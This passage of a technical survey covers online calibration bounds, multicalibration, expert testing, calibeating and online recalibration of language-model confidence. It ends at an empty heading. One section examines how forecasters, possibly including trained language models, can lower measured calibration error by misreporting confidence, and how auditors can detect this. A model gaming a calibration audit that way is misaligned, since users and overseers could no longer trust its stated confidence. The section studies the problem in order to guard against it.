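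The lower bound of T<sup>0.544</sup> on K(T) therefore does not limit how well forecasts can serve the people who act on them. This matters more for theory than for practice because, ignoring constants, √T log T falls below T<sup>0.544</sup> only when T exceeds about 10<sup>46</sup>. It falls below the grid algorithm's T<sup>2/3</sup> much sooner, at about 24 million forecasts, though the true crossing point depends on the constants.

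### Calibration within groups

All of these measures weight every occasion equally, so a serious failure on a few cases may not show in the total, as happened with the agent with 100 irreversible steps. Suppose a system states 0.99 confidence for each of 10,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong. Its record is perfectly calibrated and K(T) is 0, even if 50 of the answers concerned high-stakes cases and the system got all 50 wrong. A user who relied on the stated confidence would have expected an average of 0.5 errors in those 50 cases.

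Multicalibration requires calibration within each of a given list of groups, which may overlap. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 because forecasts that are calibrated overall can be poor for people of a particular age, sex or race. Let g(x<sub>t</sub>) be 1 if case t belongs to group g and 0 otherwise. The multicalibration error is the largest K(T) in any group:

$$\mathrm{MC}(T)=\max_{g}\sum_{p}\Bigl|\sum_{t:\,p_t=p}g(x_t)\,(p_t-y_t)\Bigr|$$

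With "high-stakes" on the list, the error in the example is 50 × 0.99 = 49.5 instead of 0.

Even so, a bound on this error may not rule out the failure. For 10,000 forecasts, T<sup>2/3</sup> is 464, more than nine times the gap of 49.5. Forecasts for a group that makes up 0.5% of cases can be wrong every time without exceeding an error bound that depends on the total number of forecasts.

If the groups depend only on the case and the list of groups is short, the developer can instead run a separate forecaster for each combination of groups. With k groups there are at most 2<sup>k</sup> combinations, so for a fixed list the error grows at the same rate as for ordinary calibration. A grid algorithm with four cells that handled only the 50 high-stakes cases would have an expected error of at most 20.4 on them. This bound is well below 49.5, but it still allows an average error of 0.41 per case,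 because 50 cases are very few for a worst-case guarantee.

Separate forecasters become impractical for long lists, since ten groups can already produce 1,024 combinations. Ghuge, Muthukumar and Singla (2025), in *Improved and Oracle-Efficient Online ℓ1-Multicalibration*, instead run one learning algorithm per group, plus another that concentrates on the groups where calibration is going worst. For N groups, the total error is of order

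$$T^{2/3}\sqrt{\log(6TN)}$$

Going from ten groups to a million raises this bound by only 37% for 10,000 forecasts, but the running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. Ghuge and colleagues also give a method that avoids checking every group, but its error is of order T<sup>3/4</sup>, apart from logarithmic factors, and it needs extra assumptions about the cases.

### Why three groups can be enough to force T<sup>2/3</sup>

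For ordinary calibration, forecasters can keep their calibration error slightly below T<sup>2/3</sup> by stating biased values that cancel earlier errors. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration can remove this advantage. In the proof, an adversary chooses about T<sup>1/3</sup> probabilities, evenly spaced between 1/4 and 3/4, and uses each equally often. In each round, it tells the forecaster the true probability before the forecast, then tosses a coin with that probability.

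The proof needs only three groups, and in each round the forecast determines which one applies:

- The forecast is at least η above x.
- The forecast is at least η below x.
- The forecast is within η of x.

Here η is a small margin of order T<sup>−1/3</sup>. Each forecast that overstates x by η or more adds at least η to the expected error in the first group. Understatements count in the second group, so they can't cancel overstatements. A forecaster that departs from x by η or more in a constant fraction of the rounds therefore accumulates an error of order ηT = T<sup>2/3</sup>.

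If the forecasts stay close to x instead, chance errors build up. With a million forecasts, the adversary uses about 100 probabilities, 10,000 times each. A forecaster who states each one exactly will have a chance error of nearly 40 at each value, or about 3,800 in total. In general, there are about T<sup>1/3</sup> errors, each of order T<sup>1/3</sup>, so the total is again of order T<sup>2/3</sup>. The forecaster could cancel them only by stating values far from x, which the first two groups penalise.

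Using a separate forecaster for each group doesn't help here, because nobody knows a round's group until the forecaster has made its forecast. A hospital or a company would also normally ask about other kinds of groups. If the groups depend only on the case, a fixed list of them cannot force a worse rate than ordinary calibration, but the paper shows that a list whose length grows like (log T)³ is enough to force T<sup>2/3</sup>, up to logarithmic factors.

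### More than two outcomes

The bounds get worse when a forecast covers more than two possible outcomes. If a system gives probabilities for four answer options, they must add up to 1, so only three can vary freely. With n outcomes, the forecast has dimension d = n − 1. Calibration then means that, across all the times the system states a particular list of probabilities, the outcomes occur with those frequencies.

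The rate follows from the same trade-off as for the grid algorithm. With a spacing of 1/m, a grid over d free numbers has on the order of m<sup>d</sup> points. Rounding adds an error of about T/m, and chance adds about √(m<sup>d</sup>T). The two are equal when m = T<sup>1/(d+2)</sup>, which gives a total of order

$$T^{\frac{d+1}{d+2}}$$

Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration*, show that this is the worst-case rate for multicalibration, up to logarithmic factors, although their algorithm does better on simpler sequences. Leaving out those factors and the constants, the rate gives these figures:

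| | Yes-or-no outcome (d = 1) | Four options (d = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Total error | T<sup>2/3</sup> | T<sup>4/5</sup> |
| Average error after a million forecasts | 0.01 | 0.063 |
| Forecasts needed for an average error of 0.1 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Forecasts needed for an average error of 0.01 | 1 million | 10 billion |

Huang and colleagues mention next-token prediction as a task with many outcomes. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the exponent is 0.99998, so the worst-case average error would hardly fall.

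Ordinary calibration with many outcomes is somewhat easier. Huang and colleagues cite two algorithms from 2025 that bring the average error below any fixed level ε after a number of rounds that is polynomial in d. But *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025) shows that when there are enough outcomes, the number of rounds must grow exponentially in some power of 1/ε. The proof uses the link between calibration and decisions, because a faster calibration method would give users less swap regret than a known lower bound allows.

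A system can avoid much of this by reporting only the probability that its chosen answer is right. This is a yes-or-no event, so d = 1 however many options there are. Calibrating each option separately also keeps d at 1, but Kleinberg and colleagues prove that it can leave some users with large regret. For example, the lists (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) both give the first option a probability of 0.5. If that option occurs too often after one list and too rarely after the other, the errors can cancel and make its forecasts look calibrated, even though a user who acts on the whole list is misled both times.

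U-calibration is still achievable at a much better rate, n√T for n outcomes and T forecasts, up to constants. With four outcomes and a million forecasts, that is 4,000, compared with about 63,000 for T<sup>4/5</sup>. The guarantee is slightly weaker than with two outcomes, because it limits each user's expected regret but not the expected regret of whichever user turns out worst off.

The table lists total error over T forecasts, for yes-or-no events unless it gives a number of outcomes.

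| Measure | What a low value promises | Best worst-case rate |
|---|---|---|
| K(T) | Every stated value matches its observed frequency, and every user has low swap regret | Between T<sup>0.544</sup> and T<sup>0.663</sup> |
| Smooth calibration error | Forecasts are calibrated once nearly equal values count together | √T |
| Distance to calibration | Small changes to the forecasts would make them calibrated | √T, at most 2√T + 1 without randomness |
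| U-calibration | No user would do much better with the base rate alone | √T |
| Calibration decision loss | No user would gain much from corrected forecasts | Between √T and √T log T |
| Multicalibration, fixed list of groups that depend only on the case | Forecasts are calibrated within each group | Same as K(T) |
| Multicalibration, groups that depend on the forecast or a list that grows with T | Forecasts are calibrated within each group | T<sup>2/3</sup>, up to logarithmic factors |
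| Multicalibration with d + 1 outcomes and a list that grows with T | Whole lists of probabilities are calibrated within each group | T<sup>(d+1)/(d+2)</sup>, up to logarithmic factors |

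## Does a good calibration record show knowledge or honesty?

A good calibration record is weak evidence of knowledge or honesty. The algorithms behind the bounds above use only earlier forecasts and outcomes, so they would be equally well calibrated on rain, medical diagnoses or coin tosses without any other information about them. A forecaster that knows the true probabilities can often lower its measured calibration error by reporting different ones.

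### Passing a test without knowledge

Foster and Vohra's result helps people who want calibrated forecasts, but it is a problem for those who want to use calibration to identify experts. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes this problem with a tester, Alice, and a self-declared expert, Bob. Before Alice sees any outcomes, Bob gives her a theory, a rule that assigns a probability to the next outcome after every possible history. Alice then accepts or rejects the theory based on the outcomes.

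Alice wants a test that is unlikely to reject the true theory. Such a test is manipulable if Bob, knowing only how the test works, can pick a theory at random and be very likely to pass whatever happens. The calibration test is manipulable because Bob can use a calibration algorithm with its random draws made in advance.

A cleverer test does not solve the problem. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) summarises Sandroni's 2003 result that if a perfectly informed expert is likely to pass a test, a completely uninformed one can be too, regardless of the outcomes. The result applies to every test that must be decided by a fixed date.

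The reasoning resembles Hart's minimax proof. Suppose the true theory passes the test with a probability of at least 95%. If Bob knew which process generated the outcomes, he could announce it and pass with that probability. The minimax theorem then implies that some random choice of theories does nearly as well against every process. For each sequence of outcomes, there is a process that produces it with certainty, so Bob's random choice must pass with nearly the same probability on every sequence. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, calls the study of such problems "strategic hypothesis testing".

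### Tests that ignorance cannot pass

Shmaya showed in 2008 that even without a deadline, an uninformed expert can pass any test that uses only the outcomes and the forecasts made along the way. If Alice assumes nothing about the process, she also has to examine what Bob's theory implies about histories that did not occur.

A simplified version of Olszewski and Sandroni's test shows how this helps. For each theory, Alice finds the smallest number n for which the theory gives a probability of 1% or less to n failures at the start and a success at some later point. She rejects the theory if that happens. For the theory that every outcome is a fair coin toss, n is 7. She rejects the true theory with a probability of at most 1%. But whatever random method Bob uses to pick a theory, there is a number N large enough that his theory's n is at most N with a probability of at least 99%. If the outcomes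 are N failures and then a success, Alice rejects Bob's theory with a probability of at least 99%.

This also shows that such a test may achieve little, because it rejects Bob only if the outcomes begin with a run of failures that could be extremely long. The full test uses a list of sequences instead of only the one with endless failures, so it can reject Bob on many more sequences. Even so, Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an uninformed expert is likely to fail it, and they do not confidently recommend it.

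Other approaches make stronger assumptions. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* gives a test that works if the process is exchangeable, meaning that the order of the outcomes does not affect their probability. Fortnow and Vohra found a test that an uninformed expert can pass only with a lot of computation. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the pass-or-fail verdict with a contract whose payments depend on the outcomes, and studies when informed experts would accept it and charlatans would refuse.

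### Beating a forecaster by its calibration error

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recommend judging experts by the Brier score instead of calibration alone. They write it as the sum of two parts:

$$B=K_2+R$$

K<sub>2</sub> is the calibration term from Murphy's decomposition. R, the refinement score, is his uncertainty term minus his resolution term, which equals the average variance of outcomes among occasions with the same forecast. Forecasters who group cases with similar outcomes have a low R, even if the probabilities they give those groups are wrong.

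To "calibeat" a reference forecaster is to beat its Brier score by at least its calibration term. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) writes this, for a forecaster c and a reference b, as

$$B(c)\le B(b)-K_2(b)=R(b)$$

Suppose the reference states a probability of 0.9 on 500 occasions, and the event happens on 70% of them. On another 500 occasions it states 0.6, and the event happens on 20% of them.

| Forecasts | Calibration term | Refinement | Brier score |
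|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.100 | 0.185 | 0.285 |
| Base rate, always 0.45 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |
| Corrected reference, 0.7 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.185 |

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated and has a better Brier score than the reference. But it does not calibeat the reference, because that requires a score of 0.185.

The corrected values in the last row are known only in hindsight. Foster and Hart's procedure comes close to them without hindsight by replacing each reference forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when the reference forecast was the same. If the reference forecast is 0.9 on five occasions and the first four outcomes are 1, 1, 0 and 1, the procedure's first forecast on those occasions is arbitrary and the next four are 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.75.

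The cost of not knowing the final frequency is small. When the i-th outcome arrives in a group, the group's sum of squared deviations from its mean grows by (1 − 1/i) times the squared error of the running frequency. The procedure therefore loses at most 1/i more on that occasion than it would with hindsight, and these losses add up to at most ln n + 1 over n occasions. If the reference uses N different values over T forecasts, the procedure's Brier score exceeds R by at most

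$$\frac{N}{T}\Bigl(\ln\frac{T}{N}+1\Bigr)$$

In the example, the allowance is 0.014, so the procedure scores at most 0.199, whatever the order of the outcomes. If the reference used 100 different values in 1,000 forecasts, the allowance would be 0.33, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

This procedure doesn't always produce calibrated forecasts. Foster and Hart also give a randomized version that does, and extend the method to several reference forecasters at once. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) presents the same idea as a form of post-processing, with a machine-learning model as the reference forecaster.

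Calibeating is stronger evidence of knowledge than calibration is, but that knowledge may come from the reference. The procedure above requires no knowledge of the subject and relies entirely on how the reference sorts the cases. A forecaster would have to score clearly below 0.185 to show knowledge beyond the reference's.

### When misreporting lowers the measured error

The strategy Qiao and Zheng found for fair coin tosses involves misreporting, because the forecaster knows the probability is 0.5 but sometimes states another value. Over 10,000 tosses, an honest forecaster's smooth calibration error averages about 40.

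Suppose a strategic forecaster states 0.5 for the first 5,000 tosses and sees 35 more successes than expected, a typical gap. Stating 0.52 then offsets this surplus after about 1,750 tosses and leaves an error of only about 0.02 × 35 = 0.7. The forecaster repeats this over the remaining tosses, in shorter and shorter stretches with smaller gaps to close.

These lies are small, adding only about 0.7 to a total squared error of about 2,500. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with larger lies. Outcomes come in blocks of three: a fair coin toss, then a certain failure, then a certain success. An honest forecaster who knows this pattern states 0.5, 0 and 1. After 1,000 blocks, the number of successes among its forecasts of 0.5 typically differs from 500 by about 13, and this difference is its calibration error.

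A strategic forecaster can bring its calibration error to exactly zero. It states 0.5 for the toss. If the toss succeeds, it also states 0.5 for the certain failure, and if the toss fails, it states 0.5 for the certain success. Each block then has two forecasts of 0.5 and one success between them, so the record is perfectly calibrated, even though a third of the forecasts give even odds on an outcome the forecaster already knows. Its Brier score is 0.167, twice the honest forecaster's 0.083.

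A forecaster that gets no feedback can also lower its expected calibration error by misreporting. Suppose it knows that 500 answers each have a 90% chance of being right and another 500 each have a 70% chance, all independent. Honest forecasts have an expected K(1000) of about 13.5, because chance errors add up separately at the two values. Stating 0.8 every time lets some of those errors cancel, which lowers the expected K(1000) to about 9.8. But the forecasts no longer separate the two groups, and the expected Brier score worsens from 0.15 to 0.16. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) proves that stating the average of the true probabilities never gives a worse result than stating each one, for the ECE with or without bins, the smooth calibration error and a version of the distance to calibration.

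### Measures that do not reward misreporting

Haghtalab and colleagues compare an honest forecaster, who always states the true probability of the next outcome given the past, with the best possible strategy for the same process. They call a measure (α, β)-truthful if, for every process,

$$\text{honest error}\le\alpha\times\text{lowest possible error}+\beta$$

where both errors are expected values. With α = 1 and β = 0, honesty is always an optimal strategy.

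Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts, but they don't isolate calibration. A forecaster who correctly gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads has a Brier score of 0.25, the same as a forecaster who is always certain but wrong a quarter of the time. Haghtalab and colleagues wanted a measure that rewards honesty and also stays low, per forecast, when someone correctly states a coin's probability of heads.

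Their solution is the subsampled smooth calibration error. It includes each forecast with a probability of one half, computes the smooth error of the included forecasts, and averages the result over all possible selections. Offsetting works badly under this measure because a surplus and the shortfall meant to cancel it will rarely be included in equal amounts. For the 10,000 coin tosses, honest forecasts have a subsampled error of about 28, and a forecaster who offset every error exactly would still have about 20. Misreporting therefore helps a little, but Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the error of honest forecasts is never more than a constant multiple of the lowest possible error. They also show that a forecaster can keep the subsampled error to order √T against any adversary.

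| Measure | The most that honesty can cost |
|---|---|
| K(T) and maximum swap regret | An error of order T instead of 0 |
| Smooth calibration error and distance to calibration | An error of order √T instead of 0 |
| U-calibration | An error of order √T instead of a constant |
| Subsampled smooth calibration error | A constant factor |
| Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score | Nothing |

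The problem also arises outside contrived processes. For any sequence of T independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, honest forecasts have a smooth calibration error of order √T, while some other strategy reduces it to a power of log T. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) also reports the gap for U-calibration, so the problem remains when calibration is measured by users' losses.

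As its title promises, *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* removes even the constant factor. A short calculation shows why this is possible when outcomes are independent and the forecaster states everything before seeing any of them. Sort the forecasts into groups by their stated values, add up forecasts minus outcomes in each group, square each total and add the squares. If case i has true probability p<sub>i</sub> and stated probability r<sub>i</sub>, the expected result is

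$$\sum_{\text{groups}}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in\text{group}}(r_i-p_i)\Bigr)^2+\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

The second term doesn't depend on what the forecaster states, and honesty makes the first term zero. Lying therefore can't do better than honesty, though some lies do equally well. In the example with 1,000 answers, honest forecasts and a constant 0.8 both give 150. Such ties are hard to avoid in a measure of calibration alone, since a constant forecast of the base rate is calibrated. The Brier score is stricter because it rewards the forecaster for stating the right probability in each case.

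### Training and auditing on a calibration record

The theorems prove that ignorant forecasters can pass calibration tests and that some calibration measures reward misreporting. They don't prove that a language model trained on such a measure would learn to misreport. How strongly they support that inference depends on the information available to the model.

In a typical audit, a model answers many questions without learning which answers were right, so it cannot run the grid algorithm or offset past errors. A model that could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones could still pass by stating its overall accuracy every time, but it would have to know that accuracy. A good result on a large audit is therefore evidence that the model, or whoever calibrated it, knew how often it is right on such questions, but not that the model knows which answers are right. A system that receives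 outcomes during use needs even less knowledge, because it can use them to correct its forecasts.

The reward for merging different probabilities also shrinks as the audit covers more answers. In the example above, merging lowers the average calibration error by about 0.004 with 1,000 answers and 0.0004 with 100,000. The more serious problem in training is probably that calibration error does not reward a model for separating easy cases from hard ones. A Brier penalty on each answer, as in Damani and colleagues' method, does reward this.

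A good score does not show that the forecaster was honest, even under a proper scoring rule. To check honesty, an auditor needs some evidence of what the model believes apart from what it states. Miao and Ungar's comparison of a model's internal accuracy signal with its written confidence begins to provide such evidence, though the signal may not amount to a belief. The auditor can prevent offsetting more simply, by withholding every outcome until the model has stated all its forecasts. The auditor can detect merging by comparing the model's Brier score with that of a recalibrated older model on the same questions.

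## What do the bounds amount to for a system in use?

After a million forecasts, the classical T<sup>2/3</sup> bound allows an average calibration error of about 0.01, which is smaller than almost any error researchers have measured in a language model. After 1,000 forecasts it allows 0.10, and several current models did better than that on ConfidenceBench without correction.

### Average errors after 1,000 and a million forecasts

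The table divides each total bound by T. Where a proof leaves the constant unspecified, the table sets it to 1.

| Bound | Average error, T = 1,000 | Average error, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Classical upper bound on K(T), T<sup>2/3</sup> | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Dai and Fishelson's upper bound on K(T), T<sup>0.66294</sup> | 0.0975 | 0.0095 |
| Dagan and colleagues' lower bound on K(T), T<sup>0.54389</sup> | 0.043 | 0.0018 |
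| Upper bound on the distance to calibration, 2√T + 1 | 0.064 | 0.0020 |

Hart's proof guarantees the first row's figures exactly but doesn't provide a usable strategy. The grid algorithm's guaranteed figures are 50% higher. The last row's figures are also exact, but they aren't comparable with the others because they use a looser measure.

The 2026 exponent makes almost no difference at these horizons. With both constants set to 1, it lowers the bound by 5% after a million forecasts, and halving the bound would take about 10<sup>81</sup> forecasts. The constants are not actually equal, and Dai and Fishelson's proof uses one of about 10<sup>20</sup> in its bound on the surviving signs, so its strict guarantee is useless for any real system. A smaller constant may well suffice, since they aimed to find an exponent.

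The lower bound's figures are also only illustrative. The earlier fair-coin argument does give a bound with an explicit constant, about 0.2√T, but this implies a minimum average error of only 0.006 after 1,000 forecasts and 0.0002 after a million.

For the company that pays 1 for a check and 10 for a wrong answer, the average loss from trusting the forecasts is at most 20 times the average calibration error. After 1,000 answers, the T<sup>2/3</sup> bound on this loss is 2 per answer. This is no help, because checking every answer costs only 1 per answer. The bound falls below 1 after 8,000 answers (27,000 with the grid algorithm) and reaches 0.2 after a million.

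### Labels and computing time

The forecaster in these theorems learns the outcome of every forecast, so T is also the number of labels. Under the T<sup>2/3</sup> bound, reaching an average error of 0.02 takes 50³ = 125,000 labelled outcomes. A company that checks 100 answers a day would need almost three and a half years to collect them. Halving the error takes eight times as many outcomes.

The grid algorithm needs about 422,000 labels for the same guarantee. A distance to calibration of 0.02 per forecast takes only about 10,100 labels. If every outcome were an independent draw with the same probability, the error would be of order √T, and 2,500 labels would be enough if the constant were 1.

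Splitting the labels among groups weakens the guarantee for each group. If 125,000 outcomes fall evenly into ten groups, each with its own forecaster, each group has 12,500 labels and a bound of 0.043. Getting the bound back to 0.02 in every group takes 1.25 million labels in total. If a group makes up 1% of cases, the system has to handle 12.5 million cases before that group has 125,000 labels.

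Handling the groups jointly doesn't help here. For ten groups and 125,000 outcomes, Ghuge and colleagues' multicalibration bound, again with a constant of 1, is an error of about 0.08 averaged over all forecasts. For a group with a tenth of the cases, this allows an average error of 0.8 per case.

Computing time rules out some algorithms. Zhang's forecaster, the efficient one with an exponent below 2/3, takes on the order of T<sup>7/2</sup> log T steps. At a billion steps per second and with a constant of 1, 1,000 forecasts would take about five minutes and a million would take about 630,000 years. The grid algorithm checks only a 100-entry table for each forecast, so a million would take about a tenth of a second. Zhang's error bound also includes a factor of log T, about 20 for a million forecasts, which outweighs the tiny reduction in error from the lower exponent.

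### Sequences that change slowly or rarely

Most systems don't face the adversary that the worst-case bounds allow for, and their success rates may stay much the same for long periods.

When the probability of success never changes, a very simple method works. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments*, describe one that divides time into epochs, each twice as long as the last. Throughout each epoch, it forecasts the average outcome of all earlier epochs. It therefore uses only about log₂ T different values, and K(T) is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. But the method has no protection against change. If an event never happens in the first 1,023 rounds and always happens in the next 1,024, the method forecasts 0 throughout the second period and is wrong every time.

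Liu and colleagues also give an algorithm that does well on stable sequences and still has a worst-case guarantee. Let q<sub>t</sub> be the probability of success in round t and p\* the median of these probabilities. They measure drift by

$$C=\sum_{t=1}^{T}|q_t-p^*|$$

and show that K(T) is at most of order

$$\sqrt T+(TC)^{1/3}$$

up to logarithmic factors. With no drift, C is 0 and the bound is √T. When C is proportional to T, the bound is T<sup>2/3</sup> again.

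Suppose a system makes a million forecasts, and its success rate is 0.7 except in 1,000 rounds, when it is 0.8. Then C = 1,000 × 0.1 = 100, and the bound is 1,000 + 464 = 1,464, or an average error of about 0.0015, compared with 0.010 for T<sup>2/3</sup>. Leaving out the logarithms favours the adaptive bound, since a single factor of ln T, about 14 here, would raise 0.0015 to 0.02. The theorem shows that the error grows more slowly on stable sequences, but it doesn't guarantee an average error of 0.0015.

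C can be large even if the success rate changes only once. If the rate is 0.9 for the first half million forecasts and 0.6 for the rest, perhaps because a new group of users has arrived, C is 150,000 and the bound is about 6,300. Liu and colleagues give another bound for such cases, √(WT), where W is the number of periods with a constant success rate. Here W is 2 and the bound is about 1,400. Ignoring logarithms, √(WT) is smaller than T<sup>2/3</sup> if a million forecasts contain fewer than 100 such periods. The algorithm does not need the value of C or W in advance.

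Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues (2026) independently found the √(WT) bound in *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration*, with a grid that becomes finer where the forecaster uses it most. The grid begins as a single cell from 0 to 1. A cell of width w splits in half once the forecaster has used it about L/w² times, where L is ln(eT) if there are no groups. At that point, the error from rounding to the cell's midpoint is about as large as the error from chance, so a finer cell becomes worthwhile.

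For a million forecasts, L is about 15. The first cell splits after 15 rounds, a cell of width 1/8 after about 950, and one of width 1/64 after about 61,000. If the success rate is stable, only cells close to it are used often enough to split, so the forecaster has few values at which errors can accumulate.

Both bounds apply to forecasters that ignore the question. If the questions vary in difficulty, the chance of a right answer can change every round, so the drift may be large even when the system hasn't changed. The more general bound of Huang and colleagues allows for differences in difficulty. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, and the forecaster's list of groups includes the two levels of difficulty. The sequence then counts as easy to forecast, even if easy and hard questions alternate.

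### Adding an online layer to a model

A deployed model already reports a confidence for each answer, which the grid algorithm ignores. Kuleshov and Ermon (2016), in *Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary*, describe a method that uses it, called online recalibration. It has four steps:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal buckets, and give each bucket its own copy of a calibration algorithm, such as the grid algorithm.
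2. When the model states a confidence, find the bucket that contains it.
3. Replace the model's number with the forecast from that bucket's copy, which uses only the bucket's own record.
4. When the outcome arrives, update that copy and leave the others alone.

If the model keeps stating 0.95 and is right 80% of the time, the copy in the top bucket will move its forecasts to near 0.8. If the success rate later falls to 60%, the copy will start to lower them.

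A recalibration layer cannot score much worse than the model it adjusts under a bounded proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. This is because the model's confidence is almost constant within each bucket, and a calibrated forecaster scores at least as well as any constant forecast. Kuleshov and Ermon prove that under an improper score, such as absolute error, no method can always both calibrate forecasts and preserve accuracy.

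Splitting outcomes into buckets loosens the bound, because each bucket learns only from its own labels. If 10,000 outcomes fall evenly into ten buckets, the T<sup>2/3</sup> bound works out to 0.10 per forecast in each bucket, compared with 0.046 for a single forecaster that sees all the outcomes.

Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor*, reduce this price as far as possible. They ask how many labels a layer needs to keep the average calibration error below ε while raising the Brier score by no more than ε². With constants set to 1, the requirements are:

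| Method | Labels needed | For ε = 0.1 | For ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuleshov and Ermon | ε<sup>−8</sup> | 100 million | 39 trillion |
| A 2024 algorithm that Hu and colleagues cite | ε<sup>−4</sup> | 10,000 | 6.25 million |
| Hu and colleagues | ε<sup>−3</sup> | 1,000 | 125,000 |

Their algorithm weights two goals, calibration and the Brier score, and adjusts the weights as it makes forecasts. In each round it draws a forecast at random, with probabilities that keep the weighted sum of the two errors small whichever outcome follows. Hu and colleagues also prove that no method can meet both goals with fewer than order ε<sup>−3</sup> labels. So the exponents below 2/3 cannot help a layer that must also preserve the model's Brier score this closely.

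The layer can preserve the model's score or improve it. Hu and colleagues combine their algorithm with calibeating, which aims for the score the model would have had if its stated confidence values had been corrected in hindsight. The combination needs about the same number of labels, up to logarithmic factors, provided the model uses no more than about 1/ε different confidence values. For ε = 0.02 the limit is about 50, and the models Dai and Wang tested used 15 to 28.

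### Learning one curve instead of many buckets

A layer can learn faster if it assumes that the correction follows a smooth curve. Platt scaling converts a confidence c into

$$p=\sigma\Bigl(a\ln\frac{c}{1-c}+b\Bigr),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

With b = 0 and two options, this is temperature scaling with a = 1/τ. In *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (2023), Gupta and Ramdas update the curve as outcomes arrive:

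1. The layer applies the current a and b to the model's confidence.
2. When the outcome arrives, it calculates how the log loss would have changed with slightly different values of a and b.
3. It adjusts a and b to reduce the loss, using a method called the online Newton step, which sets the size of each adjustment from the slopes it has seen so far.
4. A calibeating step corrects what the curve gets wrong, for example by grouping similar outputs and reporting how often earlier answers in the group were right.

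The online Newton step keeps the total log loss close to that of the best fixed curve in hindsight, but even the best curve may be badly calibrated. For example, if answers with medium confidence are right most often, no choice of a and b can fit them, because the curve only rises or only falls. The guarantees for the calibeating step hold for any curve used before it.

In the tests in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, the uncorrected model and a Platt curve fitted only once did worst by a clear margin. The tests also included a compromise that refits the curve at intervals, such as every 50 or 100 outcomes.

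### Online corrections for language models

*MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) compares six online corrections for the confidence that language models write out. Armstrong's own method, also called MARGIN, divides confidence into three bands. For each model and band, it keeps a moving average of how often the answers were right and another of the stated confidence. It multiplies each new confidence by the first average divided by the second. If answers in the top band have been right 60% of the time with a mean confidence of 90%, a new 90% becomes 60%. For bands with few observations, the method relies more on the model's overall ratio.

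The other five methods also updated separately for each model:

- Two histograms replace a stated confidence with the success rate of earlier answers in the same bin. One uses the last 200 outcomes, and the other gradually reduces the weight of old ones.
- Two windowed methods calculate the model's success rate over its last 200 answers. One reports that rate as the confidence, and the other uses it to scale the stated confidence.
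- A simple version of online Platt scaling applies the curve to c itself instead of its log odds, and takes one small step after each outcome. It starts by turning 0.95 into 0.72. If that answer is wrong, the next 0.95 becomes 0.69, and if it is right, 0.73.

Nine models answered one set of questions and then a different set. The corrections kept what they had learned from the first set and continued learning during the second. After each question, every correction received feedback on which models had been right. The table gives the ECE on the second set.

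| Change of questions | No correction | MARGIN | Online Platt | Other four methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval to BigCodeBench (coding) | 0.668 | 0.130 | 0.153 | 0.281–0.435 |
| MBPP to BigCodeBench (coding) | 0.668 | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.251–0.404 |
| MMLU science to MMLU-Pro business | 0.187 | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.069–0.074 |
| GSM8K to MATH (mathematics) | 0.262 | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.051–0.087 |
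| HumanEval, then stricter tests of the same programs | 0.086 | 0.036 | 0.019 | 0.027–0.048 |
| MBPP, then stricter tests of the same programs | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.040–0.051 |

MARGIN beat all five alternatives on both changes to BigCodeBench, with 95% intervals that exclude zero. On the change to business questions, it beat four, and the comparison with online Platt scaling was inconclusive. In mathematics, MARGIN beat only online Platt scaling, and the interval narrowly excluded zero. All ten comparisons under stricter tests were inconclusive.

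MARGIN's lead in coding may come mostly from how quickly it discounts old outcomes. Each model answered at most 144 BigCodeBench tasks, so a window of 200 outcomes still included some from HumanEval at the end. MARGIN's moving averages cover only about the last 25 outcomes in a band. When Armstrong slowed them to cover about 200, MARGIN's ECE after the change from HumanEval rose to 0.47, worse than that of any other method. He used one fixed setting for each method without tuning it, so a shorter window might have closed much of the gap.

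In a test of 18 models on BigCodeBench, where the methods started with no earlier history, four of the five alternatives had a lower ECE than MARGIN, by 0.04 to 0.09. In all these tests, results from different models and 100 random question orders are combined before ECE is calculated, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, and the ECE for a single run of a single model could be higher.

The corrections improved some decisions. In the tests without earlier history, Armstrong had the 18 models vote on the best program, weighting each vote by confidence. With MARGIN's corrected confidence, the share of tasks solved rose from 87.9% to 92.3% on MBPP and from 13.9% to 27.9% on BigCodeBench. The small gain on HumanEval was inconclusive.

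These results depend on having a label for every model's answer, which is practical for code that a computer can test. When each method received labels only for the model with the highest corrected confidence, MARGIN's ECE after the change from HumanEval to BigCodeBench was 0.465, compared with 0.130 when every answer was labeled.

None of the six corrections has a worst-case calibration guarantee. They are all deterministic, and an adversary can force a K(T) of at least T/2 on any deterministic forecaster. Armstrong's one theorem assumes independent outcomes with a fixed success rate, and explains why MARGIN learns equally fast from right and wrong answers. If it learned twice as fast from wrong answers, it would estimate a true success rate of 60% as about 43%.

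### Correcting confidence without labels

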